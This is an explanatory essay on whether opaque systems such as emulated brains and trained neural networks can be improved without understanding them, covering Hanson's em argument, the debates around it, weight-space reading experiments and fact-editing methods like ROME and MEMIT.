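# Whether opaque systems can be improved quickly without understanding them

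## What it means to improve a system nobody understands

An opaque system is one that works although nobody can say how its parts produce its behaviour. The human brain is an example, and so are the large artificial neural networks behind modern chatbots and image recognisers. People have always improved some opaque systems. Farmers, for example, bred better cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. It is less clear whether the same sort of improvement could go far, or go fast, in a mind that runs on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson considered copied human brains, and argued that people who could copy a brain without understanding it could tweak it but not usefully redesign it. Neural networks have meanwhile improved very quickly, although the people improving them mostly cannot explain what goes on inside them. Whether this progress conflicts with Hanson's argument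 depends on what "understand" and "improve" mean.

### Emulations

An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, copied cell by cell, that behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one, but *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how it might be done. Scientists first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes when signals reach it. They then take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and load the data into a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the assembled model should respond to inputs much as the original brain would have. Its builders might still not understand how the brain's larger organisation produces a thought.

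Programmers routinely move a program to a new computer without understanding how the program works. Suppose a useful program runs only on an obsolete computer. One option is to watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one. The other, as Hanson explained to the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Writing the emulator requires understanding the old machine but not the program. In a brain, the cells correspond to the old machine. Hanson says an em, or emulated brain, would need only cheap computers, detailed enough brain scans, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals.

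Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) made the same distinction more formally in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap. Knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. They thought someone could know the first completely and still have no insight into where intelligence comes from. They also distinguished an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would probably invent something plausible if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

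The idea that emulating a brain requires no theory of thought is still a hypothesis. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or the emulation might also need the supporting glial cells, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once, or individual proteins. If many of these details are needed, researchers would have much more work to do at the level of cells, but they still wouldn't have to explain thinking.

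The practical work is far behind the idea, and nobody has yet uploaded even a fly. In 2026 researchers released a wiring map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Hobbyists soon had it "playing" video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, and the largest piece anyone has mapped down to the synapse is about a cubic millimetre. The em is still a thought experiment, but it is useful because it isolates a case where people know the parts of a mind and not its design.

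### Neural networks, weights and recipes

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, followed by two layers of 32 units and then ten outputs, one per digit. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and this network has roughly 26,000 of them. Once the layout is fixed, the weights determine everything the network does.

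People write the training recipe, and the training code sets the weights. The recipe is the human-readable part of how a network is made, and consists of the architecture (the layout of layers and units), the data, the objective that scores the outputs, and the training code. The code runs through the examples repeatedly and nudges all the weights in whatever direction lowers the error. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares the weights to knobs. An engineer chooses the architecture, the data and the objective, an optimiser turns the knobs, and afterwards no one can explain why any single knob is set where it is. The procedure works very well for the digit network, which classified 96.7% of new images correctly after training on 60,000.

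The makers of a neural network can understand the code that trains it without understanding, in any useful sense, the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast the sizes of the two. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn what those lines do in an ordinary course. Training then produces millions of weights. Someone could print out all the weights and follow every multiplication without being able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. As with the em, complete knowledge of the parts does not explain how they are organised.

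Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the result is so much harder to understand than the recipe because some skills have no short description. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but people have written instructional books about Go for a very long time without reducing it to anything comparable. Recognising everyday objects depends on many particular facts about the world (balloons are rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them), and there is no reason to expect those facts to compress. The recipe can be short because the data supply them. Lillicrap and Kording allow that somebody may find a compact description one day.

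### How unreadable the weights are

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could name the game a small network played by looking at its 17,253 weights. Astra could also write the weights of a working game-playing network directly, without any training. Until recently, it was safe to write that nobody could read a network's weights.

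Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that the networks Astra wrote were quite transparent. Astra's network for the game Breakout used only 4% of its weights. Two language models independently translated it back into Python code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A Breakout network trained the usual way uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small. This suggests that networks are opaque because an optimiser sets their weights, not because they are made of weights.

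The digit network shows why optimisers are useful. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write weights for it by hand, the resulting networks were readable but averaged 49.6% accuracy, against the 96.7% that training reached with the same layout. Even comparing each image with the average picture of each digit scored 82%. Breakout has a short winning strategy that one can write down and convert into weights, but nobody knows of one for recognising handwriting.

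Reading the weights of a trained network is also shallower than it first looks. Much of the information that identifies a game is in the first layer, whose weights line up with positions on the board. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted these weights as a heatmap with a few lines of code and argued that a person could recognise most of the games from the picture. On three games that Goworek and colleagues made up, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. One classifier sorted pictures from a well-known public dataset into types of vehicle and animal, and Ahmed shuffled the order of its outputs. Claude still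 found that the outputs fell into two groups, but it misinterpreted every pair of classes it went on to interpret, apparently because it relied on the order it remembered. This was a single run, so the result is suggestive at best.

These networks are all tiny. Even a small language model such as Qwen3.5-0.8B has some 40,000 times as many weights as the Breakout network. The people with the most experience of reverse-engineering large models have lately turned to narrower goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, and now puts more of its effort into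 nearer-term safety work. Both teams still study the insides of models, but the systems people care most about remain highly opaque.

### Four things people call understanding

Mechanistic understanding is knowing which internal parts of a system do what, well enough to predict the effect of changing them. A mechanic who can trace a rattle to a loose heat shield and predict that a new clamp will stop it has this understanding. Builders of an em would lack it above the level of cells, and makers of large networks mostly lack it too.

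A sourdough baker may know nothing about the microbes in the dough but still know the recipe: which flour, how much water, and how many hours at what temperature. Knowing how the loaf was made doesn't help the baker repair it once it is baked, but it makes the next loaf easy to vary. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network without its recipe is of little use beyond the exact task it already performs, whereas someone with the recipe can change it and train another network.

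Empirical regularities are measured patterns that predict results without explaining the mechanism. A farmer who has recorded fertiliser use and harvests for twenty years can forecast fairly well what another sack per field will yield, without knowing any plant chemistry. The forecast may fail badly outside the range of the records. In deep learning, the best-known regularities are scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's error from its size, the amount of data and the computation used to train it.

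The least demanding of the four is the ability to measure whether a change helped. A dairy breeder can raise milk yields without any theory, by weighing the milk and keeping the daughters of the best cows. But the measurement has to capture what the breeder wants, and selecting on milk alone may produce high-yielding cows that are lame.

*Hyper-Representations* (2024) makes a similar division. It lists three ways to learn about a network: test its behaviour, study the settings that generated it, or analyse its weights. These correspond to measurement, the recipe and the mechanism. The paper also warns that the relation between a network's settings and its performance is indirect and highly non-linear. Someone who understands every line of a recipe may therefore still have to run a new version to find out whether it is better. Regularities deserve a separate category because they sometimes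 let people skip that step, or at least try a small version first.

An em and a neural network are both opaque, but the makers of a neural network start out with the recipe for producing it, because they wrote it. The owners of an em would have good models of cells and could measure how well the em did its job, but they would not have a recipe. A person's brain comes from evolution, growth and decades of experience, and a scan copies only the result. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the biological rules of growth and learning may be much easier to understand than the finished brain, but somebody would have to discover them separately.

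### Can it improve, how fast, and do the gains compound?

Asking whether people can improve a system they don't understand tends to blur together three questions: whether they can improve it at all, how fast they can improve it, and whether the gains compound, meaning that each improvement makes further improvements easier.

The dairy herd shows that a system can be improved without the gains being fast or compounding. Progress is slow because breeders have to wait for calves to grow up. The gains accumulate over the generations, but they don't compound, because a better cow doesn't make anyone a better breeder. Gains in machine tools can compound, because a more accurate lathe can cut the parts for a lathe that is more accurate still.

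When a system takes part in its own improvement, that second pattern is called recursive self-improvement, because the system's gains make it better at producing further gains. Goedecke gives superhuman skill at improving language models as the kind of ability that could start this process. An AI system that writes better training code for its successor would count, even if it understood its own weights no better than its makers do. Progress can still slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, even though each gain helps produce the next.

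How suddenly machine intelligence might advance depends a good deal on whether large improvements require mechanistic understanding. If they do, progress depends on a difficult science, and people would probably see it coming. If a recipe, some regularities and a decent test are enough, the limits are computing power, data and the time that experiments take, and AI systems that run the experiments themselves might improve ability very quickly. Copying could also cause sudden change. Hanson expected the arrival of ems to be a sharp transition even if nobody knew how to redesign their brains, because a trained worker in software can be copied as fast as factories produce the hardware.

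## Hanson's argument that emulated minds would resist redesign

Hanson expects emulated minds, or ems, to multiply, speed up and become cheap to run, but to stay recognisably human for a long time because nobody would know how to reorganise them. They could still have large effects, much as a firm could transform the legal profession by copying its best lawyer a million times without making the lawyer any better at law. Hanson argued this over more than twenty years, in an essay, a blog debate, a book and some emails, and gave more than one reason for it.

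### The steps of the argument

Hanson's 1994 essay already contains the core of the argument. He compared making an em to moving a program to a new machine without understanding the program. He also argued that people with a limited understanding of the brain would not modify it much. He was writing about ordinary humans with computers and gadgets attached, who he thought would remain the same sort of people inside, but the reasoning also applies to the first ems because their builders would understand the brain just as poorly. He added that evolution has mostly left the brain's old systems alone and wrapped new ones around them.

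Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described a whole society of ems and made this one of his starting assumptions. People will still understand brains poorly when ems arrive, he supposed, so nobody will be able to reorganise an em usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". Combined with his other writing, this gives four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can build an em by modelling the small parts of a brain, without understanding how those parts together make a mind.
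2. When the first ems run, people will still lack that understanding, and it will come slowly.
3. The parts of a brain depend heavily on one another. A change to one part tends to require changes to others, and only somebody who understood the whole would know which.
4. A brain's abilities come from a great many parts that each contribute a little, so no single change would improve the whole very much.
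5. Therefore trial and error can find small useful changes, but a useful redesign has to wait until people understand brains far better.

Not understanding how an emulated mind works doesn't by itself make it hard to improve. Doctors prescribed aspirin effectively for about seventy years before anybody knew how it worked. Hanson therefore needs a reason to think that people tinkering with an em wouldn't stumble on similarly useful changes, or much better ones. His claims about entangled parts and about many small contributions supply that reason, and most of the dispute is about them.

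Hanson does expect quite a lot of tinkering to succeed. His book mentions 1,000 useful mind tweaks, which are small adjustments that people find without understanding the whole mind. The number comes from an argument about wages. Once employers can choose among 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 tweaks, Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages to within about four times the cost of an emulated mind's hardware and upkeep. He also thinks emulated minds might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, or weaken their interest in art, sex or parenting, but are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely.

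These changes could be large by ordinary standards. According to Bayesian Investor's 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson allows that tweaks might raise intelligence fairly quickly, at most doubling IQ, before returns diminish. IQ scores only rank people, so "doubling" has no exact meaning, but an average person whose IQ rose to 200 would outrank practically everybody alive. Hanson calls the tweaks limited because he thinks they would leave his picture of the em economy mostly intact.

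### The brain as object code

Programmers write source code, which has named parts and often comments explaining what each part is for. A program called a compiler then translates it into object code, the long list of machine instructions that the computer runs. Object code does the same job, but the names and comments are usually gone, and it is very hard to read.

In June 2016, on the future-technology mailing list Extropy-chat, Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki disagreed about whether people could use many scanned brains to construct a generic one, free of anyone's particular memories. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine that they had dozens of tangled, decades-old financial programs that all did similar work, and had to produce a generic financial program from the object code alone. He thought this would be very hard, and that constructing a generic brain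 would be hard for the same reason.

Suppose two of the old programs calculate interest differently, one rounding every month and the other at the end of the year. Anyone can copy either program perfectly, but writing the generic version requires finding the instructions that do the rounding and working out whether the difference is a legal requirement, a bug or an accident. The object code doesn't record the reason. Similarly, a brain scan would record how strong a connection is but not what it is for.

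Hanson had made a similar point in March, in a message that Smigrodzki (2016) quoted and answered in *sciam blog article*. Hanson wrote that even 100 megabytes of code can hold a great deal of complexity, and that it could take an awfully long time to figure out tangled object code of that size. A hundred megabytes is about two and a half million lines of forty characters.

In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson later offered an explanation of why brains would be like this. Engineers keep large programs manageable partly through modularity, which means limiting how much the parts depend on each other, so that a change to one part forces few changes elsewhere. Hanson argued that evolution could not use much modularity because brain tissue takes up scarce space and energy. A programmer who needs a new function can simply start a new file, because computer memory is plentiful. Adding an ability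 to a brain meant growing more tissue, deleting something old, or finding a more compact way to organise what was there. Over a very long time, he thinks, this produced code that is well organised and well integrated but hard to separate into pieces.

Hanson argues that emulated minds would be hard to redesign because the brain fits many functions into limited hardware, so the same parts often serve several purposes. Changing one part therefore tends to disrupt others. A system with hardware to spare can keep its functions separate, which makes it easier to add or change one without affecting the rest.

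This differs from the 2016 picture of the brain as spaghetti code. Both pictures make a brain hard to edit, but they differ on how much successful editing would improve it. A clever enough engineer could clean up a messy brain and perhaps get much more out of it, but if evolution has already spent ages tidying brains, more of the easy improvements are probably gone. Hanson's argument for slow redesign is compatible with both pictures, but a prediction that redesign would eventually bring huge gains fits better with the view that brains are messy.

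The comparison with object code also has a weakness. Hanson himself notes that brains are much more robust to local damage than written software, perhaps because they have more redundancy. People lose brain cells throughout life and keep functioning, whereas one wrong instruction can crash a program. Because small changes would be less likely to break an em, someone altering one blindly would get many more tries than someone doing the same to old financial software, though most of the changes might still do nothing useful.

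### Software rot

Hanson often adds that code rots. As people adapt a program to new conditions, each patch makes it more fragile and harder to change, until it is cheaper to write a new one. Programmers can postpone this by refactoring, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does, but he told Smigrodzki that refactoring is very hard and has only limited success. He was still defending the general claim in a 2025 podcast interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*. Rot would be a serious problem for ems because nobody could write a replacement brain from scratch, so their owners would have to keep patching the existing one.

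Hanson predicts that individual ems would become less flexible as their brains adapted to particular circumstances. After a few centuries of experience, an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. Firms could work around this limit by keeping an archived copy of the younger em and training that copy instead.

In *Can you think of exceptions?*, a commenter on Hanson's blog doubted that brains rot. The commenter argued that mental decline may just be biological, since muscle and liver cells also decline with age although their tasks never change. They added that neural networks are very different from human-written software and don't seem to rot. If that is right, an emulated mind with no ageing cells might stay flexible far longer than Hanson expects.

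The evidence for rot is even weaker for the basic design of the brain. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson saw little sign of rot in the older, evolved systems that people use to learn. Elsewhere on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he observed that generalist species seem to keep their ability to adapt over very long periods, even after many adaptations. Evolution may have discovered design principles that humans don't know yet. Rot therefore gives some reason to expect old ems to become less flexible, but little reason to expect that a long series of tweaks would degrade the design they all share.

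### Many parts, small gains

Opacity and complexity are separate obstacles to improving a system. Nobody knows what to change in an opaque system, whereas complexity here means that so many parts contribute to each result that changing one makes little difference. An accountant can understand every line of a budget with a hundred equal expenses, but halving one expense cuts the total by only half a percent. Conversely, doctors once had no idea what aspirin did in the body, yet a single pill made an obvious difference.

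Hanson's main support for the complexity claim is a passage from his book, reproduced in Muehlhauser's (2016) *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In it, he argued against the idea that a small team could discover a powerful new AI architecture, improve it in secret and take over the world. He compared brains to ecosystems, bacteria, cities and economies, all very complex systems "where architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail". He also said that in sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture had mattered only modestly for performance.

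His most specific evidence concerns intelligence tests. Hanson cites brain research suggesting that many distinct modules contribute to each mental task. This could explain why people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, even if the brain has no central component for intelligence. If a brain had 100 modules and each task used a random 60 of them, two tasks would have about 36 modules in common. If each score were the sum of the quality of the modules used, and quality varied independently between modules, the correlation between the two scores would be about 0.6. This brain would produce the correlation without having a central module that an engineer could upgrade.

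Speeding up one of many modules in such a mind would barely speed up the whole. If 100 modules work on a task in turn for one second each, the task takes 100 seconds. Halving one module's time cuts this to 99.5 seconds, which makes the mind about 0.5% faster. Even if that module became instantaneous, the task would take only 1% less time. When a part takes up a fraction *f* of the total time, making it *k* times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*k*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the halving example, *f* is 0.01 and *k* is 2, which gives about 1.005.

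This depends on the modules taking roughly equal time. If one of them took 40 of the 100 seconds, halving its time would save 20 seconds and make the whole mind 25% faster. An em's owners could look for a slow module like this by timing each one, without understanding what it did. But they would need to know where each module began and ended, which may be difficult in a densely connected brain.

Small gains can also add up. Halving the running time of all hundred modules doubles the speed of the mind, and ten rounds of this, or a thousand fixes, would make it about a thousand times faster. Hanson evidently doesn't expect his thousand tweaks to produce anything near that speedup, so he must also believe that good tweaks run out, overlap, or interfere with one another. These assumptions are reasonable for a tangled system, but they need separate evidence.

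Complexity affects how many fixes a large improvement requires, and opacity affects how hard each one is to find. Hanson's expectation that improvement would be slow depends on both. If fixes were very easy to find, a mind made of many small parts could improve quickly even though each fix was tiny.

Human evolution is also a counterexample to the claim that brains hold no large, easy gains. Hanson says that human brains seem to differ only modestly from those of other primates, yet humans came to dominate the planet. Bayesian Investor suggests that tweaking an emulated bonobo might therefore produce something superhuman, and that this would require only small changes to Hanson's assumptions about how adjustable such brains are. Hanson answers that the original difference let humans innovate faster but did not directly make them much better at things, and that they beat other primates mainly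 by sharing culture. On this account, a small change had enormous consequences because it took humans past the threshold where a species shares culture well enough to accumulate knowledge. Hanson would need to believe that no similar threshold lies just above the human level.

Hanson's evidence is also weaker than his confident wording suggests. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the sources Hanson cited supported much weaker claims than the ones he made, and Muehlhauser agreed. The idea that a mind is a mass of capable detail is plausible, but the evidence he lists mixes measurements with analogies and his own impressions of AI research.

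### What Hanson does not claim

Hanson thinks ems would become cheaper to run. In a blog debate in November 2008, he said the first successful project would try many ways to cut corners in running its em, while checking that the em stayed sane. He expected savings of several orders of magnitude, or about a thousandfold, to come easily, and further savings to be hard to find quickly. He thought a few key insights would help a lot, but most of the gains would come from many small improvements.

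In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson (2016) guesses that the em economy might double every month or so. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Most of this growth would come from making more ems rather than from innovation, so the economy could grow quickly even if the ems themselves never improved.

Hanson allows that emulated minds might eventually be redesigned. In 1994 he wrote that people might eventually learn enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging copies of a person or splitting off partial minds. That would end the era he was describing, and he found it hard to predict anything beyond it. In 2008 he expected a vast new range of innovations in expanding and reorganising minds. He thought people would pick the easy ones first and, from his experience in AI research, that the rest would be very hard, although such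 a wealthy society might manage them. In a question-and-answer session quoted in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he said that emulated minds would eventually find ways to make their brains smarter, but he wasn't sure it would make much difference.

Whether redesign would be slow, as Hanson claims, depends on how time is measured. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he says his favourite measure of how long something lasts is the number of times the economy doubles. A typical em in his book thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the era of ems might last only a year or two by the calendar. Ems could study their own brains for two thousand years of their own time without making fundamental progress, then succeed, and a human outside would have waited two years. On Hanson's argument, redesign would take an enormous amount of research, but if ems did the research,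 it might still arrive very soon by ordinary human standards.

Hanson also expected AI built without copying brains to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived, and that forecast has done badly. J. Storrs Hall, commenting under Muehlhauser's post in 2016, already thought it very shaky to expect emulation to come first. Neural networks now do a great deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a fly. But this affects whether Hanson's world will ever exist, and his argument about redesign is about whether people could improve an em's mind if they had a working em and did not understand it.

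### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expected a self-improving machine to advance explosively, was Hanson's main opponent in the 2008 debate, but the two partly agreed about ems. Yudkowsky also thought the software of a human brain would be difficult to modify without superhuman intelligence, and he regarded ems as people in silicon who would do what people already do, only faster.

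He found the thousandfold saving implausible. Even if people could emulate a bird, he said, it is a much stronger claim that they could make the emulation several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how the bird works. He doubted that anyone could do this for a mind without understanding it well enough to write an AI from scratch. He also argued that a technology that could make an em a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would be powerful enough to upgrade the em. It was therefore hard to see how Hanson could claim both that ems would be cheap to run and that they could not be improved.

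Hanson replied that the savings were relative to the first emulation, which would probably be far too detailed because its builders would not know which features of a cell mattered. Suppose they tracked ten thousand chemical quantities at every synapse and only a handful affected behaviour. They could drop half of the quantities and check whether the em still acted normally, then try another half if it didn't. Ten successful halvings would cut the work by a factor of 1,024 without anybody learning how the em thinks.

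This answers the first part of the objection well. It also explains why complexity doesn't prevent improvement, although Hanson doesn't put it this way. Improving one module out of a hundred helps with only a hundredth of the work, but a simpler model of a synapse applies to every synapse of that type, so it benefits the whole brain.

Reducing the computation an em needs is also easier to check than improving its mind, because the trimmed version can be compared with the original. If it gives the same replies, remembers the same holidays and does the same work, the change has succeeded. By contrast, someone trying to make a lawyer wiser has no wiser lawyer to compare the result with.

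The second part of the objection is stronger, and the reply about excess detail doesn't really answer it. A thousandfold saving lets the owner run a thousand copies for the old price, or one copy up to a thousand times as fast, which is an upgrade for many purposes. More importantly, a team that can alter a mind, test it and restore the old version after a failure has most of what it needs to search for improvements. It could try random variants, or enlarge one region at a time. Hanson's mind tweaks would presumably come from this kind of work.

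The disagreement is then about how much room for improvement a mind has. Everyone expects a first emulation to contain a lot of unnecessary detail, because its builders wouldn't know what to leave out. Whether the brain's organisation has comparable room for improvement, and whether small steps would lead there, is an empirical question that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could settle in 2008. Yudkowsky was right that the same tools would serve for removing detail and for improving the organisation, but they might not work equally well for both.

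The search would also raise moral problems. A failed experiment on an em might drive a person mad, and Yudkowsky accused Hanson of describing torture and murder as if they were ordinary business practice. Hanson answered that testing shortcuts on a willing em, or on oneself, was not obviously unethical. Even with volunteers, decent researchers would probably run fewer and milder experiments than their computers allowed.

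Another participant, Carl Shulman, disputed the premise that understanding would come slowly. He asked whether a million copies of ems, working at a thousand times human speed, would really fail to build a superhuman AI within about a month. They could experiment on working emulations to find out precisely how human minds function. Neuroscientists today have no such emulations. With one, a researcher could record every cell, repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting state and change one thing at a time.

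Hanson did not address this question in his next comment. He wrote that his scenario assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that other scenarios would need other posts. Earlier in the exchange he had said that it would take some time to learn to modify human nature substantially. He may be right, but Shulman had found a real tension in the scenario. Ems would be hard to redesign because people don't understand the brain, but they would also be the best tool anyone had ever had for learning how it works.

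### Smigrodzki's objection

Smigrodzki thought Hanson overestimated how much there was to understand. He accepted that the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled and wired in detail by the genes. But he argued that the cortex is highly modular and probably runs a fairly uniform algorithm, and that most of the complexity in an adult's cortex comes from learning. He gave the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. He expected a description of its learning algorithm to be many times shorter than a description of the program after millions of games.

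In June he applied this argument to ems. The old financial programs in Hanson's analogy were written line by line, he said, whereas a brain organises itself from basic principles and local input. If those principles are orders of magnitude smaller than the structures they produce, people need to learn only a few of them to build a generic human mind. He added that brain–machine interfaces with a few hundred electrodes can already bypass the cerebellum, the spinal cord and other structures and still move a limb. He took this to show that the brain can be divided into useful functional pieces.

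Hanson replied that plenty of existing software learns, usually through statistics. He asked Smigrodzki to replace the financial programs with dozens of old statistical ones, and argued that someone who had only their object code would face the same problem. He added that short source code can also produce long object code in ordinary software, for other reasons. He said nobody knew that brains are more modular than typical software, that they embody only a few principles without masses of other necessary detail, or that their different parts all use the same "language". He considered the limb experiment a single piece of evidence, and said that calling the brain a different type of software sounded like wishful thinking.

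The later success of deep learning supports part of Smigrodzki's argument. Short training recipes produce networks that nobody can read, so the great complexity of a finished mind doesn't prove that the rules that made it were very complex. But people wrote those training rules, and the brain's own rules might be longer and might depend on a lot of genetic detail in the same older regions that Smigrodzki agreed were tangled.

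Hanson's reply is more convincing about the difficulty of recovering the rules. Even if the brain has a short source code, a scan supplies only the object code. Someone would still have to work backwards from the scan or study how brains grow, and short source code can still be hard to find. The makers of an artificial network avoid this problem because they wrote the source code.

If researchers did find the brain's rules, they could change them and grow a new mind instead of trying to rearrange an adult one, whose tangled structure makes it hard to edit. This would require a model of how a brain develops, and in 1994 Hanson doubted that early emulation technology could provide one, even for a scanned child. With such a model, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would complete a twenty-year upbringing in about a week.

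## Changing a finished network directly

Hanson supposed that blind changes to a mind mostly do harm. No ems exist to test this on, and the closest available substitute is a trained neural network. Its weights are in a file, so anyone can copy the file, change some of the weights or rearrange the layers in the copy, and give both versions the same test. Researchers have made precise edits aimed at a single fact, and they have also made crude changes to whole layers without knowing what the layers do.

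Most of these experiments use transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The layer adds its results to the hidden state instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a prediction of the next token.

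### Editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a language model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They then ran each sentence again with random noise added to the numbers representing its subject, here "Space Needle". Over 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one hidden state to its original value. Restoring a single hidden state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points, and most of the effect came through the MLPs.

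This suggested that a middle MLP works somewhat like a lookup table. A pattern of numbers representing the subject goes in (the key), and a pattern carrying facts about the subject comes out (the value). Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one entry in the table. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Find the key. ROME runs about 50 short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the numbers that reach the second weight matrix of one chosen MLP. Call the average *k* and the matrix *W*.
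2. Find the value. Without touching the weights, ROME searches for a list of numbers *v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it. A penalty discourages any *v* that changes how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains the same sort of thing.
3. Change the weights. ROME replaces *W* with *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

The new matrix turns *k* into exactly *v*. Many different changes to *W* would do this. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it gives the change that least affects the layer's output for those keys.

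Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, since the model could not already have learned them. Before editing, GPT-2 XL assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases, and afterwards it did so in essentially all of them. On reworded questions, the figure rose from 24.7% to 96.4%. Answers about similar subjects, which should have stayed the same, went from 78.1% correct to 75.4%. On the larger GPT-J, ROME lowered this score from 83.0% to 78.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of one layer lowered it to 10.3%.

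Even after a successful edit, a model doesn't update related knowledge as a person would. Meng and colleagues had to edit "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Changing one fact also led the model to make up others. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

ROME is still good evidence that people can edit a network precisely with a partial mechanistic understanding of it. The method required knowing roughly where the network stores facts and how an MLP retrieves them, but not how the rest of the network works. The edit corrects stored facts but doesn't improve the network's reasoning.

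### What happens after many edits

The same research group extended the method to many facts at once in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). This version, MEMIT, computes a small correction for each fact and spreads the corrections over several MLP layers. It could handle about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer's matrix as (*M* − *WK*)*K*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹, where *K* holds all the new keys side by side and *M* holds the values they should produce.

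The reported success rates for all these methods were too high, because the tests gave the models a lot of help. For example, an edit might be meant to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married. If the model began with the wrong name, the usual test supplied "Horacio" anyway and gave credit if the model continued with "Coppola". It also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any nonsense that followed. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on whole answers they wrote themselves. It took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong and used six editing methods to insert the right answers. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% in earlier work. ROME fell from 95.5% under the old scoring to 58.5% on the same questions, and a method called GRACE fell from 98.3% to 1.2%.

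Those were single edits to a fresh copy of the model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already reported a steady decline in GPT-J over up to 2,000 successive edits, as each new fact disturbed neighbouring ones. Models edited with MEMIT lost just over a third as many earlier edits as those edited with ROME, but MEMIT damaged neighbouring facts too.

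Newer methods delay the decline but don't reliably prevent it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares MEMIT, which ignores earlier edits, with AlphaEdit, which takes them into account. AlphaEdit did much better, but by 2,000 edits the success rate of both methods had fallen sharply, and the edited models had lost much of their ability to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the researchers applied all the edits in one batch, the model still worked after 10,000. So the weights have room for thousands of new facts, and the damage comes from adding them one after another.

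This looks a lot like software rot, in which each patch makes the next one riskier. A possible remedy is to keep a list of all the edits, go back to the original network and apply them together, much as the owner of an em could go back to an archived copy. That only works for changes that somebody can specify in advance, which is possible for facts but not for most skills.

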